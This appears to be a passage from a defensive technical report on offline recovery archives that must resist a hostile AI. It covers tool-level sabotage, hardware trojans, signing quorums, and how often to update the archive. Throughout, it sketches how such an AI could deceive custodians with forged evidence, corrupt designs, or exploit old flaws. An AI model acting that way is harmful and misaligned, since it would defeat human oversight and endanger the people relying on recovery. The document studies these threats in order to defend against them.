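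SentinelOne compared the rules with software from the period and found that the closest matches were LS-DYNA 970, PKPM and MOHID, which engineers used for work such as crash tests, structural analysis and water modelling. A later analysis, Symantec's *Fast16*, confirmed LS-DYNA as a target and added AUTODYN, another simulation program. It does not mention PKPM or MOHID, so the evidence for those two is weaker.

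According to Symantec, the malware interfered only with simulations of high explosives, and almost certainly targeted nuclear weapons research. One method began to reduce the calculated pressure when the simulated material reached a density of 30 grams per cubic centimetre, and would have cut it to 1% of the true value at 60. If the reduction was linear, the pressure at 33 would have been only about 10% too low. An engineer who tested the same infected program on a simulated car crash would have got the right answer.

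SentinelOne points out that repeating the calculation on a separate system would have exposed the sabotage. But the malware spread through the facility, so other computers on the same network would probably have given the same wrong answer, however many were used.

Going back to an older version of the software might not have helped either. The rules covered up to ten versions, and the attackers seem to have added an older version after a newer one. Symantec suggests that the users may have noticed something odd and gone back to the older version, which the attackers then targeted too. Nobody outside the operation knows how the users reacted or how much damage the malware did.

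A hostile AI could use the same method against the designs in a recovery archive. If an infected program calculated the thickness of a pressure vessel, the drawing would contain a wrong number but no malware, so it would pass every scan at the import station. Cleaning the computers afterwards would not correct the drawing. Chip designs have a similar weak point in timing analysis, which checks that signals arrive when they should. Hashmat and colleagues suggested but did not test an attack that makes a faulty design pass this check.

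Custodians need to check the tools that produced a design as well as the design itself. For each important calculation, they should store the inputs, the program and its version, and a record of which computer ran it. They should then repeat the calculation with a different supplier's program, on a computer that has never shared a network, a drive or an installation disc with the first, and compare the results. The comparison should include the extreme conditions the design has to withstand, because tampering may affect only those results. A physical test or a rough calculation by hand is also useful, since malware cannot alter it.

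The project files may carry code, as the infected Step 7 projects did, so custodians should also keep the dimensions, settings and parts lists as plain text.

### Comparing a finished chip with its layout

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested whether microscope images could reveal changes made to chips at a factory. One team made ten changes to the layout of each of four chips. It changed the design files because it could not alter finished chips, according to Tupe (2023) in *German Researchers Devise New Method to Detect Manipulations in Chips*. The other team ground and etched away the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope, and used software to compare every cell with the layout.

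| Chip generation | Cells compared | Changes found | False alarms | Time to take the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nanometres | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | About 34 hours |
| 65 nanometres | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | About 23 hours |
| 40 nanometres | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | About 53 hours |
| 28 nanometres | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | About 36 hours |

Overall, the second team found 37 of the 40 changes, with 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells. A person could check 517 cells by eye, so the method is practical for a laboratory with the right equipment.

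But the first team chose its changes at random, and a skilled attacker would choose ones that are hard to see. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, studied the same images and found pairs of cells that look the same but do opposite things. The 28-nanometre chip had five such pairs. Swapping two cells in a 28-nanometre layout of a small processor could give every program full control of the machine, including the ability to bypass firmware checks. They did not manufacture the altered chip.

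The cells have nearly the same visible structure, so sharper images alone would not solve this problem. Designers can avoid it by leaving those cells out. When Dorschel and colleagues excluded nine cell types from the 28-nanometre design, its area, delay and power use each rose by less than 0.05%. An attacker could still insert one of the excluded cells, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced. Anyone storing a chip design for later manufacture should make this change before sealing the archive.

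Imaging also destroys the chip, so custodians can examine only a sample. If a factory put a hidden circuit in one chip out of every 100, a random sample of 20 would miss it about 82% of the time. They would have to destroy about 300 chips for a 95% chance of including a bad one.

### If the factory is compromised

Even a perfectly verified design does not guarantee a trustworthy chip, because the factory can make something else. The imaging studies assume the attacker only adds or swaps ordinary cells. An attacker who fully controls the factory could also change the material inside the transistors without changing their visible shape. Dorschel and colleagues conclude that no practical defence exists against an attacker with unlimited control of manufacturing. Custodians can still make such an attack less likely in three ways.

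**Storing finished machines.** As with old software, chips made before a hostile AI existed can contain only backdoors that people planted, provided the chips have been in secure storage ever since. Custodians could choose a date before AI systems had much influence on chip design or factories, and buy complete machines and spare chips made before it. Second-hand machines may carry malware from their earlier owners.

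The firmware needs particular care because it can return false data to any program that inspects it. Custodians should read the firmware's memory chip with a separate device and compare a hash of its contents with hashes from other machines of the same model, bought from unrelated sellers. This can expose tampering with one machine, but not a backdoor that the manufacturer put in all of them. Disk drives and network adapters have their own firmware, which is often harder to read, so simple machines with few such parts are preferable.

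**Using reprogrammable chips.** A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuits people can configure after manufacture. The factory does not know which design the chip will hold or where each part will go, so it would struggle to plant a hidden circuit aimed at that design. It could still tamper with the parts that load the configuration or connect the chip to the outside. *Granite* (2026) reports that open tools processed a design that has machine-checked proofs for one of these chips, although the researchers had not yet tested the design in a complete system.

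**Designs can be kept simple enough for older factories to make.** According to Linux Pro Magazine's *Changing the Chip Industry*, open chip projects mostly use 90- to 180-nanometre processes, while the most advanced factories have reached 3 nanometres or less. More factories may be able to make an older design, so custodians could order the chips from two factories that have little in common. Older designs are also easier to inspect, since all three changes missed in the imaging study were on the newest chip. But older factories also depend on computers, which a hostile AI might have compromised.

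The costs below are rough engineering estimates, not results from these studies.

| Option | Cost in performance | Shelf life |
|---|---|---|
| Stored machines | No faster than the best machines of the chosen date | Possibly decades for well-packed chips. Batteries and some capacitors fail sooner, and flash memory may lose its contents after ten or twenty years |
| Reprogrammable chips | Often several times slower than a fixed chip of the same generation, and less energy-efficient | Similar to other stored chips, but useless without a readable copy of the configuration and the tools to load it |
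| Older factories | At 130 nanometres, at best similar to a PC from the early 2000s, and probably slower with open tools | The design lasts as long as people can read it, but the factory, its materials and its skilled staff must still be available |

An archive could use all three in turn. People would start with the stored machines, which work immediately. They would use them to run the design tools and configure the reprogrammable chips. New chips from an older factory would take months at least, so the stored machines would have to last until those chips were ready. Custodians should therefore test a few of the machines every year, replace worn parts, and rewrite ageing flash memory from a known-good copy of the firmware kept on a write-once disc.

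## Who may write to the archive, and how is a bad addition undone?

No person or machine should be able to add anything to the archive alone. Custodians can prevent this by dividing the work among four roles and requiring several people to approve each import. A skilled attacker may still get something past all of them, so custodians should store each addition separately so that they can leave a bad one out of a later restoration. The examples below come from internet infrastructure, software updates and backups for AI agents, and applying them to a recovery archive is an extrapolation.

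### Four roles

The import procedure ended with two custodians signing the record and copying the files to a disc. An archive with enough people should split the work further.

| Role | Job | Why this person should hold no other role |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing | Names the release and explains why the archive needs it | A proposer who believed a false security notice would start the checks already convinced that the file was urgent |
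| Examining | Runs the checks and records the file's hash on paper | An examiner with a vote would be approving their own test results |
| Approving | Reads the evidence and votes | An approver who could also write discs could write a different file from the one the others approved |
| Writing | Copies the approved file to a disc | A writer who had also run the checks could swap the file afterwards and vouch for it |

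The machines need the same separation. If the import station also wrote the discs, malware that took it over during the checks could swap a file at the last moment, as the intruders did at SolarWinds. A separate computer should therefore write the discs, copying files without opening them. Another machine can then read the disc back so staff can compare the disc's hash with the one the approvers signed on paper.

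### The root key ceremony

The internet's name system turns names such as example.org into numerical addresses. One cryptographic key at the top of the system, the root key, lets computers check that nobody has altered the answers they receive. IANA, which manages the root, keeps this key in special signing devices and uses it at filmed, scripted meetings called key ceremonies. IANA usually holds four ceremonies a year, according to its *Root KSK Ceremonies*, so the method is practical for routine use.

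Under IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2020), each trusted person may hold only one role, and using the key takes at least seven people from four roles. IANA's 2025 edition keeps both rules. The seven people get to the key like this:

1. A ceremony administrator and an internal witness enter the safe room together.
2. Two safe controllers each open one safe. One safe holds the signing device and the other holds a set of deposit boxes.
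3. Three of seven "crypto officers" open their boxes, which contain the credentials that activate the device. Each box needs the officer's own key and a second key that the administrator holds.

The crypto officers come from the wider technical community. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) bars them from being affiliated with the organisations that run the root. It also forbids anyone to be alone in the ceremony room or the safe room, and it has outside witnesses confirm that the staff followed the script.

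Each ceremony includes an import much like an archive's. Verisign, the company that publishes the root's data, prepares a file of keys for signing a month or two beforehand, according to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023). IANA's staff compute the file's hash and confirm it by another route, such as a phone call. At the ceremony, a Verisign representative whom the participants know can read the hash aloud, in person or over a loudspeaker. Alternatively, the signing system can check a cryptographic link to the previous request. For an archive, the representative should come in person, because an AI could imitate a familiar voice.

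The signing computer has no hard drive and its system image is a reproducible build (Pavez, 2018, *KSK Ceremony Laptop and OS Replacement*), so there are few ways to hide changes to it. After the ceremony on 12 November 2026, IANA published the annotated script, footage from three cameras, the logs, and the system images with their hashes on its *Root KSK Ceremony 63* page (2026).

An archive could copy nearly all of the root ceremony's procedure, but its witnesses would learn less. Witnesses at a root ceremony watch people sign a short list of keys, while those at an archive would watch someone write gigabytes of software to a disc and could confirm only that the disc held the file the approvers had chosen.

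Custodians also need a plan for when people can't travel. NLnet Labs' *Supporting DNSSEC Key Signing Ceremonies* advises organisers to prepare for a crisis in which too few witnesses can gather. If an archive's approvers cannot meet, it receives no additions for a while. Restoring from the archive should require fewer people than adding to it, perhaps any two custodians, because otherwise an attacker could prevent recovery by keeping a few custodians away.

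### What a quorum can and cannot prevent

A quorum is the minimum number of custodians who must approve an action together. Suppose an archive has five approvers and requires three votes. Each approver has a 5% chance of being compromised, independently of the others. There are ten ways to choose three people from five, so the chance that exactly three are compromised is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or about 0.00113. Including the chance that four or five are compromised brings the total to about 0.00116, or 1 in 860.

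IANA also assumes that 5% of its trusted people are dishonest, and puts the chance of a successful conspiracy below one in a million. This figure is plausible. IANA requires at least two people for each of the four staff posts (administrator, witness, and the controllers of the two safes). With exactly two people in each, the chance that every post includes a dishonest person and at least three crypto officers are dishonest is about 1 in 3 million.

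Both calculations assume that people go wrong independently. But a hostile AI could show all five approvers the same false evidence instead of corrupting them one by one. It might forge a security notice and support it with a false test result from the import station they all rely on. The third column of the table assumes a 5% chance that one such deception convinces all five. The last column assumes that each approver has a 10% chance of being unable to attend.

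| Votes needed | Chance of a bad approval if approvers fail independently | Chance if one deception might convince all five | Chance that enough approvers can attend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 5.1% | 99.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 5.0% | 91.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 5.0% | 59.0% |

If the same deception can fool several voters, the three-vote rule is about 44 times weaker than it looks. Requiring more votes hardly helps and makes meetings much harder to hold.

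The 5% is only an illustration, but there is good evidence that AI can be very persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In text conversations about British policy, AI moved people's views 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite competitive debaters did. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% ended up supporting it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% across the groups of human persuaders. People were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt their partner had lied had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

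These were survey participants discussing politics with a stranger, whereas custodians would be judging technical claims that they could test, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often custodians would be fooled. The findings on why AI did better are more useful. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than debaters who had received coaching. The effects also faded, with the AI's falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again five to ten months later.

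Approvers should therefore not discuss a pending import with outsiders in live chat. They could limit each proposal to one printed page, check every claim on it, and vote some weeks after reading it. These steps would reduce an AI's advantage but not remove the danger. The slowed-down AI was still as persuasive as a trained debater, and an attacker could repeat the message before the vote.

Giving each approver different evidence would probably help more. One could visit the supplier, another could rebuild the program on their own computer, and a third could get the hash from a university abroad. The AI would then need several false stories that agreed with each other. Letting one unexplained objection hold up an import would also make sense, although an attacker could exploit that rule to keep a genuine fix out.

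### The Update Framework

Software distributors also face attackers who withhold updates. The Update Framework (TUF) is an open specification for delivering updates safely even when attackers control the network or have stolen some of the signing keys. Work on it began in late 2009, after Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers.

TUF's *Security* page describes several attacks that an ordinary signature does not stop, including these:

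- **Rollback:** the attacker supplies an old, genuinely signed version with known flaws.
- **Freeze:** the attacker keeps supplying the files a computer already has, so its owner never learns that a fix exists.
- **Mix-and-match:** the attacker combines files that were never current at the same time.

TUF divides the authority to sign among four roles. Each role has its own keys and a signing threshold, which is the number of those keys that must sign before a computer accepts the result. If the threshold is three, a thief with one key can't approve a file. The second column follows TUF's *Roles and metadata*, and the third gives a possible way for an archive to adapt each role.

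| TUF role | What it signs | Offline version |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of trusted keys and thresholds for all the roles | The same list, printed and kept at every site |
| Targets | The hash and size of each approved file | The same, signed by a quorum of approvers |
| Snapshot | The current version of every such list, which prevents mix-and-match | One snapshot for each dated set of additions |
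| Timestamp | The hash of the latest snapshot, with a short expiry date | A numbered, dated page signed on paper |

The timestamp role needs the biggest change. An automated system with an online key signs a new timestamp at regular intervals, so a computer that stops receiving them can tell that something is wrong. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls this "by far the most controversial part" of the design, because it addresses a narrow threat. An archive has no live connection for receiving regular timestamps, but custodians could number every addition and record when they expect the next one. If page 14 listed an update for June and nothing had arrived by August, they would know to ask why.

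Expiry dates cause another difficulty. Under TUF, all the signed lists expire, so that nobody trusts old information indefinitely. People restoring from an archive ten years later would find every list out of date, and software that strictly enforced expiry would reject the whole archive. An offline version should display the expiry date as a warning and let people continue.

Rollback protection also relies on a computer keeping a record of the newest version it has received. A blank machine used in a recovery has no such record, so people would have to read the latest version number from the printed pages, preferably at two sites. They may also want to restore an older version because they distrust the newest one. The restoring software should allow this, but only after displaying which later versions it is leaving out.

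TUF also relies on computers regularly checking for updates and replacement keys. The connected machine that downloads files for the import station can do this, so it can use TUF unchanged wherever a supplier supports it. Behind the air gap, custodians have to bring in new key lists by hand.

TUF, like an ordinary signature, cannot show that an approved file is safe. If attackers obtain enough root keys to reach the threshold, the specification advises assuming that they have already taken over the affected machines.

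### Storage that nobody can rewrite

Custodians could mark files as read-only, but an attacker may be able to replace a file without editing it. Chen, Denis and colleagues tested this in *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026), using AI agents that run on a user's own computer and keep their memory, instructions and settings in ordinary files. They assumed that an attacker had already taken control of the agent, then tried six ways of changing a memory file. Removing permission to write to the file stopped three, but the agent could still delete the file, replace it, or restore the permission and then write. Stronger controls stopped all six but also blocked an update the operator had approved.

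The same study compared backups in storage the agent could write to with backups in protected storage outside its authority. Both allowed recovery when the attack damaged only the agent's files, but only the protected backups survived when the attack also destroyed every backup it could reach. In a further test with protected storage, the researchers recovered from all eight attacks they tried. They assumed that the operating system and the storage itself were sound, which is not a safe assumption for an archive facing a hostile AI.

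Write-once discs put the protection in the material. The drive burns marks that no software can turn back into a blank surface, though it could still ruin a disc by burning over the data. Custodians should therefore read archive discs only in drives that cannot write. (Some online storage services also describe their backups as "immutable", but that usually depends on software, which an attacker might take over.)

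The archive can grow without anyone changing what is already there. Its baseline is the oldest complete snapshot, which custodians never alter. Each later import goes into a layer, a dated set of additions on its own discs. A restoration starts with the baseline and adds whichever layers people still trust.

Somebody could still swap a whole disc for a different one. A hash tree makes that detectable with a single line of printed text. For a layer with four files, it works as follows:

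1. Compute the hash of each file, giving h1, h2, h3 and h4.
2. Join h1 and h2 and hash the result to get h12. Do the same with h3 and h4 to get h34.
3. Join h12 and h34 and hash the result. This last hash is the root of the tree, and the custodians print it.

Changing any file changes its own hash, the hash above that, and the root. To check file 3, a person needs the file and two other hashes, h4 and h12. They hash the file to get h3, combine it with h4 to get h34, combine that with h12, and compare the result with the printed root. Together, h4 and h12 are called a membership proof.

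Each doubling of the number of files adds one hash to the proof. For 2³⁰ files (about a billion), a proof needs 30 hashes, or 960 bytes at 32 bytes each. A plain list of all the files' hashes would take about 34 gigabytes. Someone who needs one pump controller's firmware during a recovery could therefore check it without reading the rest of the archive.

Custodians should also include the previous layer's root when they compute each new root. The latest root then covers everything back to the baseline. To alter layer 2 undetected, someone would also have to alter the printed roots for layer 2 and every later layer at every site. But hashing cannot detect a backdoor that was already in a file when it was hashed.

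### Withdrawing a layer without erasing it

Restoring an older copy usually loses good material as well as bad. In backup tests by Chen and colleagues, every successful restoration also removed one legitimate update. The researchers had added that update after making the backup, so the result doesn't show how much a real user would lose. Without an attack, the median session changed one of the agent's files, and the average ranged from 0.15 to 2.09 files depending on the kind of work.

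Storing updates in separate layers can reduce how much custodians lose when they undo a bad addition. Suppose an archive has a baseline and six layers, and researchers discover a backdoor in a compiler from layer 3. If the archive held only complete snapshots, custodians would have to return to the last one made before the compiler was added and give up everything added since. With separate layers, they can leave out layer 3 and keep most of layers 4 to 6.

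Custodians can't automatically keep everything added after a bad compiler, because it may have built some of the later programs. They should rebuild those programs from source with a compiler from layer 2 or the baseline. To find them, custodians need a record of which tools built each item. Without that record, they would have to distrust all the later layers.

To withdraw a layer, the custodians write a numbered notice that gives the layer's root hash, the reason, the affected items and the people who decided. They print the notice, include it in the next layer, and move the withdrawn discs to a separate shelf in sealed, clearly marked bags. They should not destroy the discs, because investigators may want to study them and the accusation may be wrong. A hostile AI could, for example, invent evidence of a backdoor to make custodians discard a good layer.

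One custodian should be able to suspend a layer immediately, and a quorum should later confirm or lift the suspension. A false alarm would then cause only a delay. Suspending the baseline might require a full quorum from the start, since it could stop a restoration altogether.

An attacker could also hide a withdrawal notice, which would have the same effect as a freeze attack. People restoring from a site that never received notice 7 might install the layer that the notice withdrew. Before they start, they should ask a second site for the number of its latest notice.

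### Several archives on different dates

If several archives import the same release on the same day, a backdoor in that release reaches all of them. Custodians can avoid this by running archives at different sites, with different people, and having each accept the release at a different time. News of a problem may then arrive before the later archives have accepted the release.

Suppose the first of four archives accepts a release after a one-year quarantine, and the others follow at intervals of either six months or a year. The table shows how many archives would accept a backdoor that stayed hidden as long as each of these earlier cases did.

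| Time hidden | Archives affected, six months apart | Archives affected, one year apart |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months (SolarWinds) | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 27 months (Flame's forged certificate) | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| 44 months (the password-stealing PyPI package) | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| About 20 years (fast16) | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The longer interval protects more archives, but the last archive to update would accept software that was already four years old, compared with two and a half years at the shorter interval. Neither interval would help against something like fast16. Like quarantine, staggering works only while outsiders can find problems and warn the custodians.

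Each site should get its own copy from the supplier instead of copying another archive's disc, which might have been tampered with there. The sites can then compare hashes, as custodians do with the two copies of each import. The sites should also have separate approvers who don't see each other's assessments before voting, because a shared report could mislead them all.

### Rehearsing a restoration

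Custodians can't know that an archive works until somebody has restored from it. IANA tests new signing devices in a similar way. Each device has to pass an acceptance test, and staff then have it sign a duplicate of a real request.

Archive staff should rehearse with copies so that a mistake can't damage the originals. The simplest way is to write three identical discs for each layer, two to store and one for rehearsals. A team then restores the system on spare machines with no network connection, using only the printed instructions. The team should include people who did not build the archive, because they will notice steps that its builders do from memory.

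The rehearsal should test people's judgement as well as the discs. The organisers could secretly change one file, to see whether the team notices that its hash no longer matches the printed root. They could also announce halfway through that the compiler in layer 3 has a backdoor. The team would have to find the withdrawal notice, leave out that layer, and work out which later programs to rebuild. If this takes three days, the organisers should record that in the archive's instructions, because a waterworks planning its recovery needs to know how long it must run by hand.

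Afterwards, staff should wipe the machines and keep the rehearsal discs away from the originals. Corrections to the instructions should go into a new layer through the same four roles, since a false instruction could do as much harm as a bad program.

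## How often should the archive be updated, and when should updating stop?

With the rough figures below, custodians would add new material about once a year, or every few months if people could easily leave out a bad addition. They would stop importing as soon as anyone had good reason to suspect a loss of control. Nobody has measured these risks for a real recovery archive, so the calculation can show which facts matter most but not the exact interval.

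### Flaws that attackers learn about later

Archived software does not change, but it becomes more dangerous as attackers learn about its flaws. AI sped this up in 2026. In April, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview to search widely used software for flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that they found more than 10,000 of high or critical severity in about a month. Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier model. An archived copy of an older Firefox would probably contain most of the 271, and an attacker could find them by studying the published fixes.

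*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an outside assessment by Epoch AI, reports that high and critical flaws recorded at 21 organisations were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Some of that rise may reflect extra spending, since the project included up to $100 million in free use of the model. The evidence is clearer for exploit development (turning a known flaw into a working attack), where Epoch AI put the model about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

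A restored system could therefore fall quickly if people connected it while a hostile AI was still running. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. The model completed one of these simulations in three of ten attempts, and every other model failed all ten. Old software flaws also stay useful to attackers. Google has seen some attackers experiment with giving AI models a library of over 85,000 entries from an old collection of such flaws.

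These figures exaggerate the benefit of a fresh copy, because most of the newly found flaws had no fix to import. By 22 May, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 high or critical flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. A patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found 202 fixes listed for 26,153 findings in September, while Anthropic's dashboard listed 421. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* had already complained that almost nothing was patched and that Anthropic had released too little detail to explain why.

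Even on the higher count, custodians who imported the newest version of everything that September would have removed fewer than 2% of those flaws. They would have gained more by waiting until a large batch of fixes had come out and passed through quarantine.

Custodians will also need fewer updates if they choose heavily checked programs. In curl, a heavily checked library for transferring data, the model found one low-severity flaw.

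### Signatures that become forgeable

An RSA public key contains the product of two large prime numbers. Anyone who works out the two primes can reconstruct the private key and sign files in the owner's name. This is easier with shorter keys, which older software often relies on.

On 6 November 2026, Google DeepMind published two results on 1024-bit RSA keys. According to 字母榜's *AI留给密码学的时间不多了* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, two AI agents repeated the calculation behind an existing forgery and cut the work from the equivalent of 1,380 years on one processor core to 391. They finished in under four days by using many processors at once. TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) explains that this kind of forgery does not require the private key.

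The other result reduces the work needed to factor keys in bulk. After some shared preparation, each extra 1024-bit key would take about a thirtieth as much work as with earlier methods. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure.

Records for factoring a single number are also rising. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, reports that an Anthropic researcher used Claude to factor an 896-bit number in September. According to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, the work took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, where a GPU-year is one graphics chip running for a year.

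Suppose an archive holds pump firmware that the manufacturer signed with a 1024-bit key in 2012. Someone who checks the signature in 2036 cannot tell whether the manufacturer created it in 2012 or an AI forged it in 2035. They could tell if custodians had written the file's hash on paper when it arrived. The pump controllers are a harder problem, because they may use the same old key to check their updates. If so, a surviving AI could send them a forged update once they were reconnected, and they would accept it.

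Newer signature schemes can also fail. In July 2026, Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a scheme that the US standards agency NIST was considering because it should resist quantum computers. Claude Mythos Preview found the weakness in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000, after experts had reviewed HAWK for two years. For the smallest keys, the attack cut the expected work from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys are still impractical to attack, and nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack makes no existing archive less safe. But custodians who adopt a new scheme would be wise to keep an older signature beside it, so that a forger has to break both.

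The situation became less clear in December. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that AI companies had told the US government about discoveries that affect some cryptography now in use. Three US agencies said there was no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, told operators of the most sensitive government networks to remove several cryptographic methods, including some used to sign software, but did not say that anyone had broken them.

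A day later, Google announced that its Chrome browser would stop trusting certificate authorities that sign with P-256, a very common method, from March 2027. *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of ‘break’ circulate* (Martin, 2026) reports that Google did not explain why it singled out P-256. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the warnings to unpublished findings at OpenAI and Anthropic. The experts consulted for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

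Many systems will be hard to change quickly. Hurst (2026) found in *Where else does P-256 live?* that 16 of the 19 root certificates behind US caller ID use P-256, and that all 16 expire in 2035 or later. IANA had planned to create the first P-256 key for the internet's name system on 30 April 2027, about six weeks after Chrome's deadline.

An archive can respond faster to ageing cryptography, because custodians can renew its seals without importing anything from a supplier. They read every disc, compute new hashes with a stronger method, and print and sign the list. The only new software they need is a hash program short enough to read in full. They have to do this while the old method still works, since afterwards nobody could be sure the files were original. Ageing cryptography therefore justifies reviewing the seals every year, but it is a weak reason to import more software.

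### Machines that old software cannot run

An old operating system may lack drivers for a newer computer's disk or network adapter, or may not start on it. This doesn't matter while the archive's own spare machines work. Suppose custodians store 40 machines and 5% of the remaining ones fail each year. About 24 would work after ten years and 14 after twenty. If people needed 20, the archive would run short sometime between those two points, and they would have to use whatever other computers they could find.

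Custodians can often deal with this by importing very little. They could store several computers of one newer model and import only the drivers it needs. If those drivers require a newer operating system, custodians would have to import that as well.

### A simple model of the interval

Suppose custodians import new material every T years. The archive's age rises from zero just after one import to T just before the next, so it averages T/2. If each year of age adds an amount a to the yearly loss, staleness adds aT/2 to that loss on average. The yearly loss already accounts for the chance that nobody will need the archive that year.

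Each import also has a chance q of carrying tampering that the checks missed, which would do damage L. There are 1/T imports a year, so tampering costs qL/T a year on average. The total is:

yearly loss = aT/2 + qL/T

Longer intervals increase the staleness cost and reduce the tampering cost. The total is lowest when a small change in T affects both equally, which means a/2 = qL/T². Solving for T gives the best interval:

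T = √(2qL/a)

With illustrative values of q = 0.005, L = 100 and a = 1, the best interval is √1, or one year. If custodians store additions in separate layers, L might fall to 10, which would shorten the best interval to √0.1 years, or about four months.

| Interval | Staleness | Total yearly loss if L = 100 | Total yearly loss if L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.04 | 6.04 | 0.64 |
| 4 months | 0.17 | 1.67 | 0.32 |
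| 1 year | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| 2 years | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.03 |
| 5 years | 2.50 | 2.60 | 2.51 |

Custodians do not need to get the interval exactly right. With L = 100, importing twice as often or half as often as the ideal raises the loss by only 25%. Monthly imports, which would be normal for a company's computers, would cause about six times the loss of yearly ones.

The same calculation can test whether quarantine is worthwhile. A one-year hold keeps the archive a year older, which adds 1 to the yearly loss and leaves the best update interval unchanged. If q is 0.005 with the hold, the total rises from 1 to 2. The hold is therefore worthwhile only if q would be above 0.02 without it, so it has to stop at least three-quarters of the tampering that would otherwise get in. It probably does so for fast-spreading attacks, but nobody knows whether it does for attackers who are willing to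 wait.

*Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (Beattie et al., 2002) examined a similar choice. It weighed the risk that a new patch would break a server against the risk that an intruder would exploit the unpatched flaw, and suggested waiting either 10 or 30 days after a patch came out. An offline archive can wait much longer. It also needs to, because a faulty patch usually causes visible trouble soon after installation, whereas an attacker designs tampering to stay hidden.

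### Where the model fails

The formula treats every import as equally risky, however much it contains. This assumption is reasonable for some dangers, such as an infected disc or a custodian who swaps a file, because each import gives the attacker one more opportunity. It is wrong for a backdoor that stays in a program's source code, because custodians who import the program once a year will also get the backdoor, only later than those who import it every month.

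Suppose instead that the risk grows with the amount of new code, and that each year's code has a chance r of containing hidden tampering. An import after T years then has a risk of rT. Multiplying by L and dividing by T gives an expected yearly loss from tampering of rL, which does not depend on T. Updating less often would therefore make the archive staler without making it safer. Only importing less would reduce the risk, either by dropping programs or by taking only selected changes. Halving the number of programs would roughly halve the risk.

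Real imports combine both kinds of risk. With rare imports, custodians also skip any tampering that someone adds and removes between two imports, an advantage that neither version includes. A yearly import would probably have avoided the malicious XZ releases this way, even without quarantine.

The chance of tampering may also rise as AI writes more of the world's software. Suppose the checks catch 75% of tampering. If 2% of the available imports have been tampered with, q is 0.5% and the best interval is one year. The best interval rises to two years if the share is 8%, and to four years if it is 32%.

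These intervals keep growing but never become infinite, because the loss from staleness grows forever in the model. In practice it may level off, since people would have to isolate a 15-year-old system just as carefully as a 10-year-old one. Suppose the loss stops growing once the archive is five years old. Replacing an old archive with a new import would then reduce the loss by 5 per year at first, falling steadily to zero over five years, for a total reduction of 12.5. The import would also add an expected loss of 100q. Custodians should therefore stop importing for good once q exceeds 12.5%. With the same checks, q reaches that level when half of all imports on offer contain tampering.

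If layers cut L to 10, no value of q would justify stopping, because even if tampering were certain, the loss would be smaller than the benefit of the import. This conclusion depends on people being able to recognise the bad layer during a recovery and leave it out.

### Four policies

**Freezing the archive** at a date before capable AI gives the strongest protection against the attacker who matters most, because no present-day AI can have written anything in it. Custodians could also spend all their time on material that never changes, so they would know it better every year. Ten reviewers, each reading 300,000 lines a year, could read 30 million lines in a decade. The main objection is that they could not fix the flaws they found, and other people would be finding those flaws too. Custodians starting today would also need copies that demonstrably date from that time, and GitHub's film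 from February 2020 is one of the few large collections that might qualify.

**Importing only security fixes** removes known flaws while letting in very little new code. But an attacker would imitate urgent fixes, and suppliers eventually stop producing them for old versions. The workload could also be heavy. Anthropic expected its scans to yield nearly 3,900 confirmed high or critical flaws in open-source projects even if the model found nothing more. At one working day each, fixes for those flaws would take one person about 18 years. An archive would need only the fixes for its own programs, which is another reason to keep the list short.

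**Refreshing everything on a schedule** gives people a set of programs that the public has already used together, with drivers for current machines. It also gives staff regular practice. But it brings in the most unreviewed code, and attackers can use a published timetable to decide when to act. If each refresh replaces the last, one successful attack could leave no clean copy.

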